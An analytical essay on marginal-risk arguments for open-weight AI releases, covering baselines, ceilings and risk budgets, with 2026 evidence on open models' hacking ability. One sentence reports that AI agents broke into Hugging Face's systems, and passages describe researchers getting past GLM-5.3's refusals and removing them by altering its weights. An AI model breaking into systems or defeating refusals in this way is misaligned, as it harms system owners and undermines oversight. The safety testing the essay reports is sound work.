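In the gradual version, each of the five companies might block 2 fewer attempts every time it reviews its safeguards. Each round adds 10 successful attempts across the industry, so after ten rounds the total has risen from 50 to 150. Williams and colleagues expect a slow decline to provoke less immediate public anger than a sudden one, although researchers, campaigners or journalists might notice it, particularly after an incident.

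A promise like OpenAI's to stay more protective than a competitor stops two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it wouldn't have prevented the sudden collapse in the first example.

A company may easily find a competitor's release to cite as justification for its own. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, noted that Anthropic had flagged Claude Opus 4 as a potentially high risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while DeepSeek published the weights of an updated R1 that scored higher on an aggregate of benchmarks. They acknowledged that those benchmarks didn't match Anthropic's undisclosed tests, so the scores don't show that R1 was equally dangerous, but a company looking for an excuse might cite them anyway.

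Companies also have reasons to keep their safeguards. Williams and colleagues mention that a reputation for safety can help a company attract customers and staff, limit damage to its name after an incident, and prepare for future regulation. These advantages are probably larger for a company that sells to banks and hospitals than for one that gives its weights away.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

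A release that only matches the baseline does not raise the level of risk. If the best available model is at 60, a hundred more models at 60 leave the level at 60. This argument is a good defence of most open-weight releases, which are variants of existing models or weaker than the leading ones. But it works only if the baseline is a model people can already download.

Defences may improve too, so that society can tolerate more capable models. Suppose they raise the dangerous level by *r* points for every release. The level of the models then reaches the dangerous level after this many releases:

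n = (80 − 60) ÷ (d − r)

With *d* = 3 and *r* = 1, the models reach it at the tenth release and pass it at the eleventh. If *r* is 3 or more, they never pass it. The argument could then depend entirely on whether defences or models improve faster.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* builds this idea into its thresholds by asking developers to consider a model's abilities, who might use it, how they might deploy it, and how much harm society can absorb. A model that is acceptable in a well-prepared society could therefore be unacceptable in a badly prepared one. Open weights can help society prepare, since defenders can run the models on their own computers and adapt them. But some defences improve faster than others. A software company can fix a flaw within days, whereas physical defences against biological weapons usually take longer and cost more. *Intolerable Risk Threshold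 Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* suggests that it may therefore make sense to set a firm limit earlier for such weapons than for cyberattacks.

A developer can also fairly blame whoever moves the frontier if its own model is only keeping up and adds no step. In the worked example, however, all seven developers moved the frontier by 3 points each. It would be odd to blame only the seventh for crossing the line, since the first six had used up 18 of the 20 points between the starting level and the dangerous one.

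### A parallel in medical devices

Since 1976, a US procedure known as 510(k) has allowed manufacturers to sell many medical devices after showing the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that each is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market. This usually doesn't require new clinical trials. The older device may have reached the market in the same way.

DePuy's ASR XL, an artificial hip with metal surfaces that rub against each other, reached the market through the 510(k) procedure. The company recalled it in 2010 because too many patients needed another operation. *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced the hip's claims of equivalence back through 95 devices and more than five decades.

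Small differences can add up across a series of comparisons. Device B may be much like device A, and device C much like device B, while C differs from A in a way that matters to patients. Similarly, the last in a series of AI models may differ from the first in a way that matters, even if each model showed "no significant difference" from the one before.

The FDA's rule is stricter than the one in the worked example because it doesn't allow a new device to be even slightly less safe or effective than the old one. Yet small changes that seemed unimportant could still accumulate. The FDA also reviewed the applications, whereas AI developers mostly assess themselves. But one bad hip implant doesn't show that such chains usually end badly, since the FDA clears thousands of devices a year by this route. Design changes in hip implants also don't all increase danger, while each new generation of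 AI models is generally meant to be more capable than the last.

### A baseline that doesn't move

The most obvious way to stop the climb is to freeze the baseline. If developers in the worked example always compare their models with the starting level of 60, the first model passes at 63. The second, at 66, is 6 points above the baseline, so it fails and would need stronger safeguards.

After a few years, this rule no longer helps to distinguish between models, because nearly every new one exceeds the old baseline by more than the tolerance. Everything then depends on the safeguards the developer applies next. An open-weight developer has few safeguards that last, so a strict version of the rule would prevent it from publishing any model above 63, even though the danger starts at 80. It might have to withhold a model at 70 even when people can already download one at 78, which would disadvantage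 honest users somewhat and protect hardly anybody.

The obvious remedy is to update the baseline date from time to time, but each update allows another small increase in risk. If a regulator moved the baseline forward when the best model was at 78, the next model could pass at 81. A fixed date limits the total increase only if someone checks that total before changing the date.

### A ceiling on the total

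An absolute ceiling deals with the problem directly by barring anyone from releasing a model above a certain level, whatever other models are available. In the worked example, a ceiling of 80 would stop the seventh release.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* takes this approach with "red lines", unacceptable outcomes that lead developers to suspend a release, and "yellow lines", early warnings that lead them to add protection. It also tells developers to check periodically whether the cumulative trend has changed the appropriate threshold for release. But it ties the intensity of testing to the closed-weight frontier, so a model at 81 might get only a light test if that frontier were at 100. The ceiling would be much more reliable if the intensity of testing depended instead on how close the model was to it.

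The ceiling also needs a safety margin. Because the test has an error of nearly 10 points, a cautious regulator might set the ceiling at 70, which would stop the fourth release, at 72. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends such margins, but advises against treating every detectable increase as intolerable, since that would penalise developers for measuring carefully. It suggests that small increases should prompt wider testing instead. Its example of a detectable but insignificant change is a 10 per cent improvement on a single measure, such as accuracy. This approach seems sensible for one model, but four successive increases of 10 per cent would take the level in the worked example from 60 to almost 88.

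#### Why total risk is hard to measure

Developers prefer comparisons mainly because setting the ceiling requires knowing roughly where the danger begins. Williams and colleagues explain that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare, depend on context and leave little evidence. Comparisons can still be meaningful when the probabilities are uncertain.

Waiting for evidence wouldn't help much. If the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack is 1 in 1,000, there is a 99 per cent chance that ten years will pass without one. If the yearly chance is 1 in 100, the chance of ten years without an attack is still 90 per cent. It would take about 3,000 years without an attack to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that a constant yearly risk was below 1 in 1,000.

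Ordinary organisations have a milder version of the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues recommend comparing an AI system with the process it replaces because the right answers needed to assess either one are often unavailable, too expensive, or known only much later.

A ceiling on capability is easier to apply than a ceiling on risk because developers can test what a model does. They would still need to decide which capabilities are too dangerous, and existing government definitions of severity could help. According to the Frontier Model Forum, Britain's National Risk Register counts an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. That definition doesn't set a limit on how likely such an event can be before a release becomes unacceptable, and choosing that limit is as much a political question as a technical one.

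A ceiling's other weakness is that it protects people mainly while nobody breaks it. Once one developer has published an open-weight model at 81, stopping the next model at 81 may achieve little against misuse. The rule therefore has to apply to all capable developers before the first one exceeds the ceiling. A company that adopts a ceiling alone bears the full commercial cost but gets only part of the benefit.

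### A budget shared between developers

Another option is to decide in advance how much risk all developers together may add. In the worked example, a budget of 15 points would allow five releases of 3 points each, bringing the total to 75.

*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a risk budget on a smaller scale, which limits how much risk each component of a single AI system can contribute. It defines risk as the expected harm over a stated period and notes that a system's risk can change when its data, computing resources or deployment conditions change. Extending such a budget across companies would be much harder. If someone published a free tool that made an old model better at hacking, that model would use up more of the budget than it did at release. If its weights were open, the developer couldn't recall them to reduce that share.

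Someone would also have to divide the budget among developers. If developers could claim points in order of release, they would have a strong reason to rush. Equal shares would reward companies for splitting into several developers, and selling the points would favour the richest. All of these methods would need tests precise enough to measure a 3-point increase from one developer's model, but the 200-question test can barely detect a 10-point increase.

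A yearly limit might be more practical than a lifetime budget. If defences could absorb an extra 6 points of risk a year, developers could together add up to that amount each year without using up the gap. This would also keep developers from getting around the limit by splitting a large release into small ones. A regulator would have to revise the limit as defences changed and would need the power to make companies wait once the year's points were used up.

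### Testing rivals as hard as one's own model

In 2025, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible and compared it with rival models that it hadn't trained that way. Testing all the models equally hard would make the comparison more accurate, but it wouldn't necessarily make releases more cautious.

Suppose a developer's new model scores 66 after extra training, while the best existing model scores 60 without it. The difference of 6 points exceeds the tolerance of 3, so the new model fails. The developer then gives the existing model the extra training too, and it scores 65. The difference falls to 1 point, so the new model passes. But the result also shows that the available level was 65 all along, only 15 points below the danger threshold. Testing both models equally therefore makes release easier under a moving baseline, while showing that less room is left under a ceiling.

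The work is expensive, because the developer has to train several large models that it didn't build and may not know how to tune well. It also produces more dangerous models that the developer must keep secure. A developer usually can't do the same with rivals' closed-weight models, because it lacks the weights and can only test the models with their safeguards on. Only the companies that built those models, or outside testers with special access, could supply the missing scores.

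### Outside checks and public notice

Companies haven't shown that they can deal with these risks through self-regulation, according to *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*. The paper cites a survey in which between 51 and 78 per cent of AI experts agreed that third parties should set the thresholds. Outsiders have less to gain from understating the risk, and a government institute that tests every company's models could keep a record of the total increase in risk. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that auditors get full access to a model's weights and internal states, because attackers will have the same access after an open release.

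But an auditor asked only whether each model stays within 3 points of the best existing one would correctly approve all seven releases. The medical device example shows that outside review doesn't help much with this problem when the reviewer compares each product only with its predecessors. The auditor also has to report how much the level has risen since a fixed date and how close it is to the ceiling.

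Outside checks take time and skilled staff, and require companies to share secrets. Özcan and colleagues note that government AI safety institutes have different priorities and mandates. They recommend that the institutes coordinate their standards, because anyone anywhere can download an open-weight model. Without coordination, a developer could choose the country with the least demanding institute.

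Alaga and Chen's recommendations are easier to carry out. They ask developers to specify whether they use a pre-AI or post-AI baseline, to be more transparent about factors that affect risk, and to prepare to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable. Specifying the baseline takes almost no effort and would let outsiders see when companies were using a baseline that shifts over time. Preparing to reduce the total risk is harder, because someone has to notice in time that it is getting too high. For open-weight models, the reduction would have to come mostly from better defences.

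The Frontier Model Forum suggests that developers could commit to safety standards at least as strict as the current industry baseline, and share enough information about their safeguards, publicly or privately, to make this possible. If "baseline" means the usual standard, this would keep one careless company from leading the others to lower their standards. But the usual standard could still fall if all the companies became slightly less strict together, because they would continue to match one another.

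Public notice can reveal such a decline if companies report changes honestly and outsiders compare them over several years. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, compares earlier and later wordings. One framework ruled out the external release of a model that provided significant uplift towards a catastrophe, but its later version allows deployment if safeguards reduce the risk to that of a moderate-risk model or lower. Another threshold originally covered models that "can" substantially accelerate AI development or had already done so, but the revised version covers only models that have already done so. A company could read the revised threshold as applying only after the acceleration had begun.

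Either change might be reasonable on its own. For instance, the earlier ban on release could have blocked a model that safeguards had made safe. But someone who read only the latest version wouldn't know that the limit had moved. A useful notice would therefore list the company's changes since its first policy as well as since the last one.

Notices may also reveal to attackers which rival has weak safeguards, and a company may leave out the details others need to check its claims. Some researchers want companies to report what a model can do, before and after safeguards, to approved government bodies. This would keep the most sensitive results private, but the public would have to rely on those bodies.

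### Releasing models in tiers

Developers also have options between publishing a model's weights and withholding them. Özcan and colleagues propose that openness should depend on demonstrated safety. Most models could remain open to everyone. For a model above a safety threshold with clear scientific benefits, developers could let only verified researchers download the weights, much as the UK Biobank controls access to its medical data. They could also offer sandboxes, protected environments where people can use a model without getting its weights.

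*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* has three zones for models. Developers may publish the weights of green models and restrict or stage the release of yellow ones, but they must suspend the release of red ones. A model qualifies as green only if it remains broadly acceptable after someone removes its safeguards. If developers discover after an open release that a model belongs in the red zone, they can only try to limit the damage through others, for instance by working with the platforms that host copies.

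Tiered access makes it harder to use one release to justify the next. If only 200 verified researchers can use a model at 81, criminals can't easily get it, and another developer can't honestly cite it as available to everyone, so the public baseline doesn't change. A developer that provides access through a sandbox can also end that access if the model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

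Restricted downloads are less secure than a sandbox. If 1,000 approved users each have a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking the weights in a given year, and the chances are independent, the chance that at least one will do so that year is 63 per cent. A sandbox avoids this problem but is less useful to researchers who need to change the model's internal workings. Both approaches cost money to run, and someone has to decide who counts as a legitimate user. A university laboratory would probably find it easier to get approval than a small company in a poor country.

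Releasing a model in stages doesn't necessarily limit how far the overall level of risk rises. Z.AI first had selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then widened access, and published the full weights after completing its evaluations. The framework that Z.AI co-wrote presents this as a good example. The staging gave defenders some time and Z.AI a chance to stop, but once the weights were out, they became part of the baseline for judging later releases.

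Keeping open-weight models somewhat behind the best closed-weight ones has a similar effect. AI Frontiers opposes such a rule but concedes that risks behind the frontier are better understood, while a model at the frontier may have unfamiliar ones. A one-year delay would let people learn from the closed-weight models first. But if closed-weight models improve by 6 points a year, open-weight models will improve at the same rate, a year behind.

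Özcan and colleagues also ask whether some models might become too capable to release safely at any level of openness, which would leave most of the world without access to them. They think withholding such models could be the safest course, especially if governments and experts in many countries agreed on it. Meanwhile, developers who value openness could help people adopt existing open-weight models instead of releasing ever more powerful ones. In the worked example, that would spread the benefits of a model at 60 without raising the level.

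## How have the available models changed since gpt-oss?

In August 2025, OpenAI compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. Developers have since released much stronger open-weight models, and a repeat of the comparison would now have to use those. These releases also allow a partial test of the critics' prediction that total capability would rise through many steps that each looked small.

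Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). These are the ECI scores of some leading open-weight models up to spring 2026.

| Released | Model | Developer | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July 2025 | Qwen3 Thinking | Alibaba | 145.8 |
| 5 August 2025 | gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI | 140.8 |
| 30 September 2025 | GLM-4.6 | Z.ai | 141.4 |
| 6 November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | 145.6 |
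| 1 December 2025 | DeepSeek V3.2 | DeepSeek | 146.5 |
| 27 January 2026 | Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot AI | 148.2 |
| 11 February 2026 | GLM-5 | Z.ai | 146.6 |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot AI | 151.6 |

gpt-oss-120b scored 5 points below Qwen3 Thinking, which Alibaba had released 11 days earlier. This supports OpenAI's view that gpt-oss didn't advance the open frontier, at least in general ability.

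Three later models in the table each set a new highest score. DeepSeek V3.2 beat Qwen3 by 0.7 points, Kimi K2.5 beat DeepSeek V3.2 by 1.8, and Kimi K2.6 beat Kimi K2.5 by 3.4. Together they raised the highest score by nearly 6 points in nine months. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for each score is about 10 points wide, and even the ranges for Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2.6 overlap. Comparisons between models may be more reliable than those ranges suggest, because the scores are based on many of the same tests. Still, a developer that approved any model showing "no significant difference" from the previous leader could have approved all three.

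Developers published the weights of several stronger models later in 2026:

- GLM-5.2, from Z.ai, on 16 June. CAISI considered it probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2 from December 2025.
- Kimi K3, from Moonshot AI, on 27 July, according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026).
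- GLM-5.3, from Z.ai, on 28 August, according to Cornelißen's *GLM-5.3* (2026).
- Kimi K3.1 Pro, from Moonshot AI, on 4 November, according to CafeF's *AI mở Trung Quốc đã đuổi kịp Mỹ chưa?* (2026), a Vietnamese news report. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) also reports that the full weights are out.
- Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, at about the same time, according to PYMNTS's *Open Models Crowd the Top as Kimi and Mistral Match the Frontier*.

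For some other models that people describe as open, the developer has only promised to publish the weights. Tencent announced Hy4 on 4 November and promised to publish its weights, but gave no date. Alibaba said in August that it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. Three months later it offered a preview of the next model, Qwen4-Max, only by subscription and announced no plan to open it, according to OhmyNews' *AI에이전트, 딥시크·텐센트·알리바바의 세 가지 답안지*. A developer that counted a promised model as part of the baseline would be citing a model that nobody can download yet and that may never be released.

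### How long do open models take to catch up?

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that leading open-weight models trailed the most capable models by an average of three months, or about 7 points on its index. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months and 8 points. An older Epoch AI estimate, cited by Özcan and colleagues, was 5 to 22 months in 2024, depending on the task. The methods differ, but the gap seems to have narrowed considerably by 2025 and stayed roughly the same since.

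*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) measures the lag of an open-weight model as the time since a closed-weight model first reached the same score on another index, from the company Artificial Analysis. On this measure, GLM-5.2 was only 3.4 months behind in June 2026, because it had just matched GPT-5.4. But the best closed-weight model, Claude Fable 5, was already 9 points ahead of GLM-5.2. The lag doesn't show how long open models will take to reach today's closed frontier, which could be much longer if closed models have just made a sudden jump.

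In July 2026, AISI found that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed-weight models at hacking, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The estimate comes from only two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from problems for a technically minded beginner to ones that take an expert with over ten years' experience. On these tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, the best closed-weight models of four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months old.

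AISI warned that its result doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the more recent jumps by two closed-weight models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. AISI tested only hacking, so its estimate doesn't cover biology.

In October, after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag in hacking at six to seven months. AISI and Epoch AI used different tests and combined them differently, so this figure doesn't show that the lag had grown since July.

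Public benchmarks may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and found that the public tests understated open models' lag by almost a factor of two. Some of that difference might come from outside companies running the open models badly for testers. If the difference is real, a four-month lag on public tests could be closer to eight months in practice.

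The gap between open and closed models also depends on what people want from them, and may be hardly noticeable for quick answers but much larger for long jobs. In November, IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026) reported rankings from Arena, a site where users compare anonymous answers and vote for the one they prefer. Kimi K3 ranked 22nd, 39 points below the leader. On the usual interpretation of such scores, users would prefer the leading model about 56 per cent of the time. In a test of office, legal and security work that CafeF describes, however, GLM-5.3 completed 2.7 per cent of the tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 12 per cent.

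### Have open models become dangerous hackers?

OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High capability in cybersecurity as a precaution when it released the model in February 2026. In June, the open-weight model GLM-5.2 matched it on AISI's short tasks. This is weak evidence that GLM-5.2 had reached OpenAI's High threshold, because it did worse on the simulated network than on the short tasks, and OpenAI's precaution doesn't establish that GPT-5.3-Codex had crossed the threshold.

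Kimi K3, the next strong open-weight model, was better at hacking than GLM-5.2 but still well short of the best closed models. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that, on average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the leading American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed-weight models completed it in six and seven. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own once given initial access, though the simulated network had no defenders who might have noticed the attack.

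Kimi K3 also shows why general rankings are a poor guide to danger. According to Xinhua, Artificial Analysis ranked it third in overall intelligence, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. But on ExploitBench, the test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it did not gain full control of the program in any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

GLM-5.3 was a much bigger step. The table shows ExploitBench scores, which give partial credit for progress towards a working attack.

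| Model | Weights published | ExploitBench | Tester |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 24% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| Kimi K3 | 27 July 2026 | 32% | UK AISI and CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | 28 August 2026 | 54% | Z.ai |
| Mythos Preview | No | 57% | CAISI |

The score for GLM-5.3 comes from its own developer, but Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 was also 24 per cent, so its testing was probably comparable to the governments'. (In its separate report on GLM-5.2, CAISI gave that model 21 per cent.)

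Anthropic then ran its own tests of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, compared its ability to build complete attacks with that of Mythos Preview. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 built a complete attack in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench (12 per cent), and Mythos Preview did so in 56 (14 per cent). The difference is small enough to be due to chance.

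Anthropic considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release and gave it only to trusted defenders, who used their head start to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. The head start lasted four to five months, from April until Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights at the end of August.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open-weight rivals as dangerous. Other evidence suggests that GLM-5.3 doesn't match Mythos Preview in every respect. Epoch AI's estimate of a six- to seven-month lag behind the best closed models puts GLM-5.3 at about their level in early 2026, before Mythos Preview existed. Cornelißen notes that Z.ai's own figures show GLM-5.3 slightly ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding flaws but behind both at exploiting them.

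But there is independent evidence that GLM-5.3 can do real damage. Software companies sometimes publish the code that fixes a flaw before users receive the update, and an attacker can study the fix to find the flaw. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 did this for six Firefox releases and produced attacks that needed only one click from the victim, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. CAISI also described GLM-5.3 as the most cyber-capable open-weight model in a September assessment that Fasano and colleagues cite.

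Testers have found that an open-weight model can build some complete attacks about as often as a closed-weight model that its developer kept from the public. One can reasonably infer that GLM-5.3 would count as High under OpenAI's framework, because OpenAI's definition of High includes removing bottlenecks to large-scale cyber operations, but confirming this would require OpenAI's own assessment.

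### Biology is harder to judge

The evidence on biology is weaker. GLM-5.2 answered more sensitive biological questions than American models, but CAISI's safeguards test measured only whether the model complied and how much detail it gave, not whether its answers were correct. A model that gave a novice wrong instructions could do badly on this test without adding much risk.

GLM-5.2 scored close to the best American models on general science. It got 91 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, compared with 93 per cent for Mythos Preview. This result is far from enough to show that GLM-5.2 could help somebody grow a virus.

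Epoch AI's index can't show which open models have reached a dangerous level in biology. Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released with stronger safeguards, scores 143.4, while o3, which OpenAI judged to be below High, scores higher, at 147.3. If Opus 4's score were the limit, Qwen3 Thinking would have exceeded it before OpenAI released gpt-oss, but if o3's score were the limit, the first model in the table to exceed it would have been Kimi K2.5, six months after gpt-oss. A developer has to test a model's biological abilities directly, as OpenAI did in 2025.

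### The reasons developers gave

CAISI found that Z.ai reported no results of its own on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2. Z.ai was much more open about GLM-5.3 two months later. It announced the model on 14 August but held back the weights, saying that the model had become better at finding security flaws than planned and that it wanted to strengthen the protections first. It said in the model's documentation that the improvement was largest in the later stages of an attack.

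*China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic's Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that a Concordia AI researcher knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. Concordia AI later wrote a risk framework with Z.ai, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the delay still seems to have been a real change in practice.

Z.ai's reasoning relied on safeguards and preparation. It added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, trained the model to refuse malicious tasks, and let selected security partners evaluate it first. But the screening and monitoring don't cover copies that people run privately. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated attempts. None of these techniques worked on the protected Claude models. Anthropic's researchers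 also altered the weights to weaken the refusals, and Kumari reports that the model could still do most of its normal tasks.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's temporary, two-week restrictions with the permanent ones at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Two weeks is long enough to fix some flaws the partners found, but not for most companies to update their systems.

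Tencent justified releasing Hy4 by pointing to its low capability, much as OpenAI had with gpt-oss in 2025. According to CafeF, Tencent removed material that teaches hacking from Hy4's training data, and its own security experts found no notable risk in the model's ability to attack computers. Hy4 scored 30.4 out of 100 on a test of designing biology experiments, well below the leading models, and Tencent concluded that it had not seen the model make biological harm significantly easier. These are Tencent's own results, but outsiders can check them once the weights are out.

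Neither explanation fits the idea that developers have approached danger in small steps by citing one another's models. Z.ai acknowledged that its model could help attackers and released it anyway, and the increase from Kimi K3 to GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench was large, at 22 points. The critics were right that total risk would rise, and the small steps on Epoch AI's index look much like what they feared. For hacking, though, most of the increase came from one large jump, which a limit on the size of each step would have caught if anyone had been enforcing one.

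Commercial pressure explains much of the rise without any argument about marginal risk. Moonshot stopped taking new subscribers three days after it launched Kimi K3, because it didn't have enough computing power to serve them. Publishing the weights lets other organisations run the model on their own machines, which helps Moonshot compete with American companies (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*). Many companies face similar incentives. *Red Lines* (2026) counts at least seven Chinese developers of highly capable models with open weights.

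Developers may cite marginal risk more often in future as a reason to release models. Z.ai and Concordia AI's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* treats the added risk as minimal if a model merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible. GLM-5.3 now makes some serious hacking capabilities fairly cheap and accessible.

Some people think this is good for defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both arguments are plausible, but Papadatos's seems stronger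 for organisations without Hugging Face's engineers.

### Weights are not enough to run a model

After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert replied to critics of open weights that running a strong model takes resources beyond its weights. He is right, and this has become more important as open models have grown. The larger gpt-oss model runs on one graphics processor with 80 GB of memory. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 GB, according to Cornelißen, or about three such processors. Kimi K3.1 Pro is a 1.56-terabyte download, and CafeF reports that running it takes a server with about eight specialised Nvidia processors. Very few people have such a server at home, so the 2026 baseline is less accessible than one would infer from its test scores.

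But an attacker can rent the hardware or use a hosted copy, and the amounts involved are small for a criminal group:

- Anthropic's researchers had a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, combine two known flaws into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of the model's time, and cost $20.40 at Z.ai's prices.
- A long run on AISI's simulated network cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, compared with about $85 for Opus 4.6.
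- The Firefox attacks cost roughly $1,000 each, which is more than most amateurs would spend on a whim but trivial for a ransomware gang.

The hardware barrier also tends to fall. In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated that models small enough for consumer graphics processors match frontier performance within a year. If that held, home computers would be able to run models with GLM-5.3's abilities in 2027. Lambert's reply is therefore a good reason to expect fewer attackers at first, particularly unskilled ones working alone, but not to expect the danger to stay limited to people with large budgets. He doesn't seem to expect that either, since he called GLM-5.3 another step towards the inevitable spread of very strong hacking capabilities.

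### OpenAI's comparison with today's models

OpenAI asked whether gpt-oss was below High capability and whether it advanced what open-weight models could already do. The answer to the second question changes quickly. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b is now about 11 points behind Kimi K2.6, which is itself no longer new. If OpenAI first released gpt-oss today, it would add practically nothing to what the best open-weight models can already do. OpenAI could also release a model 10 points stronger than gpt-oss and truthfully say that an open model at that level already existed.

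The models' hacking abilities have changed even faster. Suppose a developer is deciding when to release a model that scored 54 per cent on ExploitBench.

| Date of release | Best open-weight model in the series | Added by the new model |
|---|---|---|
| Late June 2026 | GLM-5.2, 24% | 30 points |
| Early August 2026 | Kimi K3, 32% | 22 points |
| September 2026 | GLM-5.3, 54% | 0 points |

An attacker could do the same things with this model on all three dates. The danger of a given capability might fall a little over the summer if companies fixed their software, or rise if more criminals learned to use such models, but the subtraction in the table doesn't include either change. The developer's added risk falls to almost nothing in under three months because another company has published a dangerous model.

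Even in September, the developer would have to check that its model wasn't easier to run or better at long attacks than GLM-5.3. For biology, it would have to rerun OpenAI's 2025 tests on the newest open models.

In biology, other companies' releases don't change the answer to the first question, because OpenAI's baseline is fixed at 2021. Both answers favoured releasing gpt-oss in 2025, so OpenAI didn't have to decide which should take priority. A model as good at hacking as GLM-5.3 might now fail the first test and pass the second.
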